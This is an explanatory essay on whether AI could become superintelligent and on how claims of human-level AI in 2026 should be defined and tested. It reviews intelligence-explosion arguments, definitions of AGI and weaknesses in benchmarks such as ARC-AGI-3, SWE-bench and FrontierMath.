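Superintelligence might not require a better kind of thought. A program runs faster on faster hardware, and it can read several books in seconds and hold far more in working memory than a person. Its owner can copy it along with everything it has learned, and the copies can share their experience directly.

Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. If a machine were only as good as one of those experts but thought ten times as fast, 10,000 copies of it would do 100,000 person-years of thinking in one year, as much as 10,000 experts do in ten years.

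Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply annual factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investments and 3 for more efficient algorithms, then round down. At that rate, a developer who could run ten copies of an AI system today could run 10,000 in three years. They conclude that AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count as well as single ones.

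Even if individual minds have a ceiling, many copies of an AI system working together might achieve superintelligence, though collaboration helps more with some tasks than others. Thousands of copies could search a large program for security flaws much faster than one could, but a thousand average chess players who voted on every move would probably still lose to a champion. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical systems gain from working together.

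### Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It would design a still better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that self-improvement would then carry it orders of magnitude further at an accelerating pace. He argues that defenders of such growth have not given enough evidence for it, not that it is physically impossible.

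Arguments for an intelligence explosion need a lot of growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares this with a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth to an infinite population by 2026.

Besides the general rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, he gives four reasons for doubt:

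- *Good ideas become harder to find.* In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
- *Bottlenecks slow the whole process.* If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but not the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster.
- *Growth runs into physical constraints*, such as the supply of energy and the size of atoms.
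- *Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.* In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance.

The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it seems, because their rating scales are logarithmic. A 400-point lead gives a player odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead gives odds of a hundred to one. So if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad asks defenders for a measure that grows exponentially, and the odds of winning are such a measure. But he can fairly answer that the odds of winning at chess don't measure general intelligence, and that nobody has said what it would mean for a machine to be a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

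He seems right that the growing difficulty of finding ideas comes from the problem and not the researcher, so machines would face it too. But progress also depends on how many researchers there are. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. They add that this calculation covers only the thinking, since artificial researchers still have to wait for experiments.

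### Chollet and the environment

François Chollet, the AI researcher who wrote the programming library Keras, argued against an intelligence explosion in "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" (2017). In his own summary, quoted by Crivello in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that intelligence is situational because a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He adds that our environment currently holds us back more than our brains do, and that most human intelligence is stored in our civilisation. He therefore expected intelligence to keep growing at a linear pace, much as science does, according to Mind Matters (2018).

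This argument depends on the premise that a better mind in the same environment would achieve little more. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes that premise in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet had mocked the idea that intelligence gives its owner almost supernatural power over the environment. Yudkowsky answers that humans seem to have such power from a chimpanzee's point of view, and that the civilisation of 2017 would look like magic to people of 1517.

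The comparison with 1517 helps Chollet at least as much, because people's tools and knowledge have changed since then, while their brains hardly have. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) makes the same distinction between individual intelligence and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of technology. The chimpanzee is the better example, because one that grows up in a human home has books and teachers around it and still never learns algebra, so the brain matters as well as the surroundings. An AI system also starts with much of civilisation's stored knowledge, because its developers train it on the written record.

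Chollet also appealed to the no-free-lunch theorem, but as the forum post *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* points out, a superintelligence would have to outperform people only in this universe.

The environment could limit how fast AI improves. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models progress as a series of discoveries that an agent has to confirm by testing. If a problem requires n confirmations and each takes time τ, no agent can finish in less than n × τ, however well it plans. Fifty week-long tests run one after another take almost a year. The model's weak point is its assumption that n depends only on the problem, since a good theory can make some tests unnecessary. The minimum time is also much shorter for software than for medicine, because a computer can run many tests in minutes.

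### A simple model of self-improvement

A more capable AI can do more research, but each further improvement takes more research than the last. In a simple model where research effort is proportional to AI capability, which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times capability doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

1. To double capability once, the research total must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
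2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. By then the AI is twice as capable, so it does research twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
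| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

When r is 0.5, capability rises by the same amount every year, which is the linear pace that Chollet expected. This growth is slow, but it eventually passes any fixed level, so it doesn't imply a ceiling. When r is 2, capability would double infinitely many times within 3.4 years. Nothing can grow to infinity, so r would have to fall at some point, and Thorstad's bottlenecks and physical constraints are reasons it might fall early.

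*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes such a decline in a similar model. In its simulations, strong feedback cuts the time between AGI and superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months, and rising research difficulty eventually ends the acceleration. The thresholds for AGI and superintelligence are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts.

The assumption that effort keeps pace with capability is generous, because research also needs people, chips and experiments. Suppose that doubling capability multiplies research effort by only 1.4, the square root of 2. The factor in step 4 becomes 2^(1/r − 0.5), so progress accelerates only if r is above 2 rather than 1.

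### Evidence from AI research in 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure how AI progress feeds back into further progress. They ask whether there would be a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In their models, an intelligence explosion may not occur if ideas become harder to find or some input runs short, whereas I. J. Good thought one would unquestionably follow once machines could design machines.

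They estimate that a self-sustaining acceleration requires each one-point rise on Epoch's index to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, a 9 per cent gain per point compounds to make research about 4.3 times as productive, while a 15 per cent gain would make it 10.8 times as productive.

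So the feedback is probably too weak at present, though Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration tentative and find signs that the effect is growing. A value below the threshold doesn't mean that AI progress is slowing, because companies keep adding staff and chips, which the calculation holds fixed.

An acceleration could also start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues give the example that if GPU kernels currently reach 50 per cent of their maximum efficiency, AI can double their speed only once. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming better at most other work, because a computer can check an algorithm's speed far more easily than it can check a business plan. Two of these researchers discuss these possibilities in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They don't find the evidence for any of the obstacles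 overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI companies have published their own figures, which outsiders cannot fully check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their code by hand to using agents that write entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic reports that its model Claude now writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent, and that code output per person is eight times its earlier level. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guesses that the steep rise after July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

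These figures show that AI researchers use AI heavily, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast research advances. Spending measures how much work the agents do, not how useful it is. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and coding is only part of the job. If coding took up half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the researcher would finish a project in 56 per cent of the original time, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

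The Decoder describes a more direct test by METR. Volunteers have competed to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that each further 1 per cent improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. METR gave six AI models the March 2026 version, which was already highly optimised, and up to $10,000 each in computing. They made only small contributions.

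That result fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot is very useful while there is fruit within its reach, but people have to pick the rest. By March 2026 the volunteers had already found most of the easy improvements, so the test was hard, and later models may do better. To find out how much AI's ability to make such advances is growing, Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish what share of their technical advances AI produced, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents.

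## What a claim of human-level AI must specify

Stiefel and Coggan's estimate of the power a superintelligence needs changed eight-billion-fold when they changed whom it had to outperform. Claims that AI has already reached human level also depend heavily on definitions. Several influential people made such claims in 2026, but they didn't all mean the same achievement.

### What people said in 2026

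In March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast. According to Financial Express' *NVIDIA boss Jensen Huang proclaims humans have already ‘achieved AGI’*, Fridman described AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth a billion dollars, and asked when it would arrive. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He explained that the standard was easier than it sounded because the company didn't have to last. *From Jensen Huang*, a page of notes on the interview, quotes him as saying, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagined an app that becomes an instant success and "kind of dies away" after a couple of months. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he puts the odds that 100,000 such agents would build Nvidia at "zero percent".

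Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was more cautious soon afterwards. "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there," he said of AGI, as R&D World reports. He expected AGI within a couple of years in a "jagged" form, much better at some tasks than others but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Kantrowitz reports in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that Brockman considers the debate about how far text models can go to be over, because he believes they will reach AGI.

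Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, rejects this framing. In a talk given in October 2025 and put online in March 2026, he called the models "deeply flawed imitators" and said that AGI "might not even be the right goal, at least right now". He prefers specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules.

The claims grew bolder in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". But *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He had never said what the missing 20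 to 30 per cent consisted of, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from better models and how much from a looser standard.

Huang wrote that weekend that "AGI has arrived". He had already declared it twice before, by the count in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, and he plainly does. The same post called for another 400,000 Nvidia chips, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*. His incentive is a good reason to check the claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. TechRadar adds that Huang had recently dismissed the term "AGI" as effectively meaningless. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it "a very poorly defined term" days before the launch, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence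 with Astra model release*.

Some academics had reached the same conclusion before Astra existed. In *Well, That Happened Fast*, Tree of Woe quotes an early 2026 Comment in *Nature* stating that "the long-standing problem of creating AGI has been solved". The Comment informally defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and it compares machines with individual people. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had announced the arrival of AGI in a 2023 essay, arguing that language models could already do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

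Others remained unconvinced in the autumn. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Astra was faster than him but did only things he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. On 8 October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation.

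### Facts and definitions

To find out whether two people disagree about the facts, we can give them the same definition and see whether the dispute survives.

Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, would probably still disagree even if both accepted every published test result, because Agüera y Arcas is asking how many things a system can do and Bach is asking how efficiently it learns. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of performance as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should learn far more from far less reading.

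Huang's March claim raises a factual question. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that this is "a hypothetical" until somebody can point to such a business built by an agent alone, or by one person with an AI model. Luria and Huang can agree on the standard and still disagree about whether any system has met it, a question that one well-documented company would settle.

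Whether an AI meets Brockman's standard, almost any intellectual task done on a computer, is also a factual question, and there is some evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. If those tasks are typical of what people do on computers, Astra doesn't yet meet the standard. But they may be harder than typical tasks, so the scores don't refute Brockman. The economist Basil Halperin, who says that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI", gives an everyday example. He asked the older GPT-5.6 to move his iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

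Marcus claims that language models often fail when a task differs from what they were trained on, and researchers can test this claim. He also makes a judgement about whether AGI is a sensible goal, which is a question of priorities that tests couldn't settle even if a machine passed all of them.

The human standard of comparison can also change unnoticed. Roytburg cites a definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult, but illustrates it with ten tasks proposed by Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Hardly any well-educated adult could do one of these tasks, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, so a system could meet the definition and fail the task. Marcus and Brundage asked for success on only eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality.

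Anyone claiming human-level AI must also specify which system they mean. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. As AGI Society points out, a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore not evidence that Astra could have solved the problem itself.

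### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. It rates breadth and performance separately, and measures performance against people who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
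| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The writing checker Grammarly |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue in chess, AlphaGo in Go |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish |

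A general system is at a given level if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks don't count. In 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1, "emerging AGI", and said that no public system had reached level 2 as a general system. They thought level 2 came closest to what many people had meant by AGI.

This explains how Agüera y Arcas could say in 2023 that AGI had arrived while others disagreed. His claim required only breadth, which systems at level 1 already have.

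The main objection is that "most cognitive tasks" has no fixed meaning until somebody lists the tasks. Translation is one task, or several thousand if each pair of languages counts separately. If "most" means more than half, a system at the 95th percentile on 51 per cent of the tasks and hopeless at the rest would be an expert AGI. A system at the 45th percentile on every task would stay at level 1, even though it might well be more useful as a general assistant.

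Comparing systems with skilled adults also sets a high standard. A good lawyer usually can't program well or translate Finnish. If law, programming and translation count as separate tasks, hardly anyone reaches the 50th percentile of skilled people on most of them, so a level 2 system would already have a wider range than any individual. The Comment in *Nature* compares machines with individuals, so by its standard a system can have human-level intelligence without reaching level 2.

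Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) tries to supply the missing list. It divides cognition into ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults, using questions kept out of the models' training data. For each ability, they would report where the system falls in the range of human scores. The paper proposes this method but does not rank current models.

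A profile of ten results contains more information than a single level. A system might score higher than 99 per cent of people in reasoning but lower than 90 per cent in learning, and an average would hide the difference. But anyone who wants to know whether the system is AGI still has to decide how high each result must be. The profile also doesn't show whether a system that does well on separate tests of memory, attention and planning can combine those abilities over a week of real work.

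### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, does set a threshold by defining AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Roytburg cites this definition. To test for AGI, the paper draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate.

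"A Definition of AGI" scores AI systems on ten abilities, each worth 10 points: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. A system has to score 100 to match a well-educated adult. In the paper, GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but no points for storing long-term memories, because it didn't retain what it learned from one conversation to the next.

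The score depends on the choice to weight the abilities equally. GPT-5 earned all its 57 points from the nine abilities other than memory storage, which are worth 90 points in total. Its score would be 63 per cent if memory storage were ignored, and 32 per cent if memory storage counted for as much as the other nine abilities together. The weights therefore affect statements such as "70 to 80% there", but not the verdict on whether a system is AGI, since a system with full marks for every ability scores 100 under any weights.

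A more serious objection is that the theory describes people. A person who is good at unfamiliar reasoning problems can usually also learn new software, so a short test predicts much that it doesn't measure. Abilities may not go together this way in machines, which is what Brockman's word "jagged" describes. A model could earn all 100 points and still be unable to do some ordinary job that any adult with those scores could learn. It would pass the published test, but many people would deny that it met the definition.

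### Majumdar's definition

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, goes further and argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning on its own. He writes AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B), which says that agent A is AGI relative to four other things:

- 𝒯, a family of tasks
- μ, a task distribution, which gives each task in the family a weight
- Π, a measure of performance on each task
- B, a budget of computing, memory, practice, time and use of tools

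An agent must then satisfy nine conditions. The basic one, breadth, is

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where τ is a task drawn at random according to μ. With θ at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, for example, the agent must score at least 0.7 on at least nine-tenths of the tasks, counted by weight. The other conditions require it to adapt to a new task after limited practice, benefit from experience of earlier tasks, combine skills, and cope with small changes to a task. It must also pursue goals that people describe only in general terms, make good use of tools, estimate its own chances of success accurately and keep within set constraints.

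Some of these conditions have odd results. Majumdar requires tools to raise the agent's average score by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.05, an agent that already averages 0.98 without tools can't qualify as AGI, because no score exceeds 1.

The main objection is that the definition has almost no content until someone chooses the tasks, weights and thresholds, and Majumdar recommends none. One of his proofs puts all the weight on a single task that the agent does well, and a company could similarly choose a convenient set of tasks. The definition can't prevent this, but it requires the company to publish its choice, so critics know what to attack.

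He also rejects "human-level" as a standard because people differ too much for the term to have a fixed meaning. This is a fair objection to the phrase on its own, but it doesn't apply to a claim that names its comparison group, such as adults with a secondary education or accountants with five years' experience, because testers can recruit and test such people.

### A small change in the tasks

Majumdar's result on fragility says that a change in the task distribution can end an agent's status as AGI although the agent itself stays the same. Suppose that an office assistant scores 1 on 95 per cent of the work, by weight, and 0 on the remaining 5 per cent, which is telephone calls. Its average is

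0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95.

The office then takes on more customers. Calls rise to 15 per cent of the work, and everything else falls to 85 per cent. The average is now

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85.

If the threshold is 0.9, the assistant qualified before the change and no longer does. (Majumdar's construction takes the 10 per cent from all the tasks in proportion, including the failed ones, so it would give 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.)

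He describes this as fragility under "arbitrarily small" changes, but he proves failure only when the change is larger than δ, the share of failures that the definition tolerates. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, moving a given share of the weight can never lower the average by more than that share. An assistant that averages 0.95 will stay above 0.9 if less than 5 per cent of the weight moves, whichever tasks gain it. Only a system right at the threshold can fail after an arbitrarily small change. His theorem on robustness has a similar fault. He concludes that the guarantee fails if a change harms performance on any share of tasks, although the guarantee itself allows for some failures.

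A claim of human-level AI should state its margin as well as its threshold. For example, a developer could say that a system averages 0.95 on the listed tasks and would stay above 0.9 under any reweighting of up to 5 per cent. Majumdar's framework allows this claim, which is definite even though it covers a range of distributions.

The same arithmetic applies to people. A clerk who is excellent at paperwork but freezes on the telephone would also have a worse year after the change. Requiring a general intelligence to do well under every possible weighting of tasks would rule out every human too, because all the weight could fall on a person's worst task. Majumdar proves that the guaranteed score under this requirement is the score on the worst task.

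### Why a general certificate is impossible and a test is not

Majumdar also claims that no program can take the description of an arbitrary agent and always determine correctly whether that agent is AGI, even when the tasks, weights, measure and budget are all fixed. His argument rests on Rice's theorem, which rules out such a program for every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

The theorem probably doesn't apply here. Rice's theorem depends on programs that may run forever, while Majumdar's agents must stay within a budget that includes time. If the list of tasks is finite, a tester could in principle run the agent on each task until its time is up and add up the scores. This might take an absurdly long time, but the procedure would be correct, so the theorem can't hold when the list is finite.

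Even if the theorem holds, it rules out only a method that is never wrong about any possible agent. A tester usually has one agent and can accept a small risk of error. Suppose the claim is that a system passes at least 90 per cent of a stated distribution of tasks. The tester draws 1,000 tasks at random, and the system passes 930. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval is then about 91 to 94 per cent, which supports the claim. If the system passes 93 tasks out of 100, the interval is about 86 to 97 per cent, so the tester needs more tasks. The tester doesn't have to read the program, and the method works equally well for a person.

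Majumdar also proves that no finite record of an agent's performance can settle whether it is AGI under every task distribution, which seems to undermine this kind of test. His proof compares a distribution on which the agent always succeeds with one on which it fails slightly more often than δ allows. But if δ is 0.1, the two are easy to tell apart, because the agent would complete 100 random tasks from the second distribution without a failure less than once in 30,000 tries. The difficulty arises when the true success rate is very close to the threshold. Separating 89.9 from 90.1 per cent takes a very large number of tasks, and adding more reduces the difficulty but never removes it completely.

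A sample from one distribution cannot support a claim about another, as with the spam filter that did worse once spammers changed their tactics. This part of Majumdar's case is sound, and is a reason to state the distribution and test again when the work changes.

He also concludes that any self-improvement scheme in which an AI certifies its own successor as AGI is ill-posed. The models of self-improvement in the previous section don't require such a certificate. They only require the successor to be better at research on average, which an AI can estimate from a sample of research tasks as well as a person can.

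### Two statements written out in full

Specifying Majumdar's four items, along with the system, the human comparison group and the threshold, is enough to make Huang's March statement and Brockman's first statement checkable. Neither man supplied all of these details, so the entries in italics are guesses at what each would accept.

| | Huang | Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| System | AI agents available in March 2026 | *OpenAI's best model at the time* |
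| Tasks | Create a product worth a billion dollars | Intellectual tasks that people do on a computer |
| Weights | All on that one task | *In proportion to the time people spend on each* |
| Measure of success | The value reaches a billion dollars, however briefly | *The result needs no correction* |
| Comparison group | *None* | *Competent office workers* |
| Budget | *Any number of agents, for a few months* | *The time and money a worker would need* |
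| Threshold for AGI | *One success* | Almost all of the tasks |
| Claim | Systems can already do this | *The model does 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks*, and will do almost all within a couple of years |

Brockman's percentage can be read as a share of tasks, though he may have meant it as a loose impression of progress. The first reading fits another remark in the same interview, that new models had gone from doing about 20 per cent of people's tasks to about 80.

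Written out like this, the two claims don't conflict. Suppose each agent has one chance in 100,000 of producing a billion-dollar app, and 100,000 agents try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent, even if every agent fails at a quarter of ordinary office work. Huang could then say that AGI is here while Brockman says it isn't, and both would be right by their own standards. Either claim could still be false, because Huang described a hypothetical company and Brockman gave no data for his percentage.

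Marcus's view does conflict with Brockman's. If language models keep failing on tasks unlike their training data, and computer work regularly includes such tasks, then OpenAI's models won't manage almost all of that work within a couple of years. Who is right depends on how often people's work contains something really new and how well the models and the office workers each deal with it, so better definitions won't settle the disagreement.

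## What test scores can and cannot establish

Developers mostly support claims of human-level AI with scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A score shows how many marks a system earned under particular conditions. To infer a capability from it, we must assume that the conditions were suitable, that the questions and marking were sound, that the system hadn't seen the answers, and that the published result is typical. In 2026, each of these assumptions came into doubt for at least one prominent benchmark.

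### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games, which players see as grids of 64 by 64 squares. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, scores players by how few actions they need. According to its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), if the human baseline for a level is h actions and a system needs a actions, the system scores

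(h/a)²

for that level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25 per cent. ARC Prize stops a system once it has taken five times as many. Later levels count for more, and no total can exceed 100 per cent.

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on the 55 games reserved for testing commercial systems. A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test.

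With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also condensed long conversations and kept its private reasoning between actions, using features OpenAI had designed for it. The table groups some of the results by how much reasoning the testers allowed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
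| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered far more than reasoning effort. OpenAI had already noticed this with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every move. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise old messages, its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

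ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses, because people can build much of the reasoning into them. In an early experiment, a harness researchers built with a few public games in mind raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. This objection applies much less to Astra's result, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products and they contain no advice about puzzles.

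Which harness is better depends on the comparison. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people taking the test remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The Standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies, because it runs them all the same way.

OpenAI compared scores from two different harnesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and the results table puts Astra's 99.9 per cent next to 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote explains that Astra used OpenAI's harness but doesn't mention that Sol's score came from the Standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7 per cent against 7.8, which is still an eightfold improvement.

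ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Unlike most real work, ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Who the humans were

When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two testers finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games by members of the general public, and only 145, or 42 per cent, reached the end. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent under the official formula. The reserved games are harder than the public ones, so even Astra's lower score of 62.7 per cent is probably better than an average person's.

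ARC Prize also reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline is the median among only those people who completed the level. In one public game just 2 of 12 testers finished, so the baseline for its last level rests on those two people. Astra was therefore compared with successful players, who are harder to beat than typical ones.

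In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum critic accuses ARC Prize of designing its metrics to guarantee high human scores and penalise machines. The accusation has some merit. At the launch in March, ARC Prize contrasted humans at 100 per cent with AI below 1 per cent, but the human figure counts games that somebody finished, while the AI figure deducts marks for every wasted action. The critic also says the formula hides superhuman performance. The formula does limit the score, but ARC Prize also published the action counts, which show that Astra needed about half as many actions as the baseline.

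Other game benchmarks have much less human data. *VISTA* (2026) compares models on several of them. It takes its human reference for the GameWorld benchmark from one person, the less experienced of two computer science graduate students. The reference for another, BabyVision, comes from 16 adults, all with university degrees. A model that beats the GameWorld reference has beaten one student, and a different student might have scored far higher or lower.

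### Faulty questions

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real faults in open-source software for a model to repair, and hidden tests check whether each repair works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on an audit of the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, mostly tests that reject correct repairs. For example, one set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

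The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If they are all practically impossible, an excellent programmer who had never seen the answers would score at most about 84 per cent. The test's ceiling at least partly explains why the best models' scores rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, which looked like a plateau in ability.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks are broken. Leading models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Models must have passed some of the broken tasks, because otherwise they could not have scored above about 70 per cent. Some of the faulty tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers thought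 weak tests were the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark. The score of 80.3 per cent could therefore be too high or too low.

Mathematicians also make mistakes when they write test questions. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says that a major update in June addressed errors in 42 per cent of them. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the correction raised scores for all models and left the rankings mostly unchanged. So a test with many errors may still rank models roughly correctly while understating what all of them can do.

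### Remembered answers

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, usually inflates test scores. OpenAI suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model recalled release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI then probed models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce details of some problems or repairs. After a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced one repair exactly.

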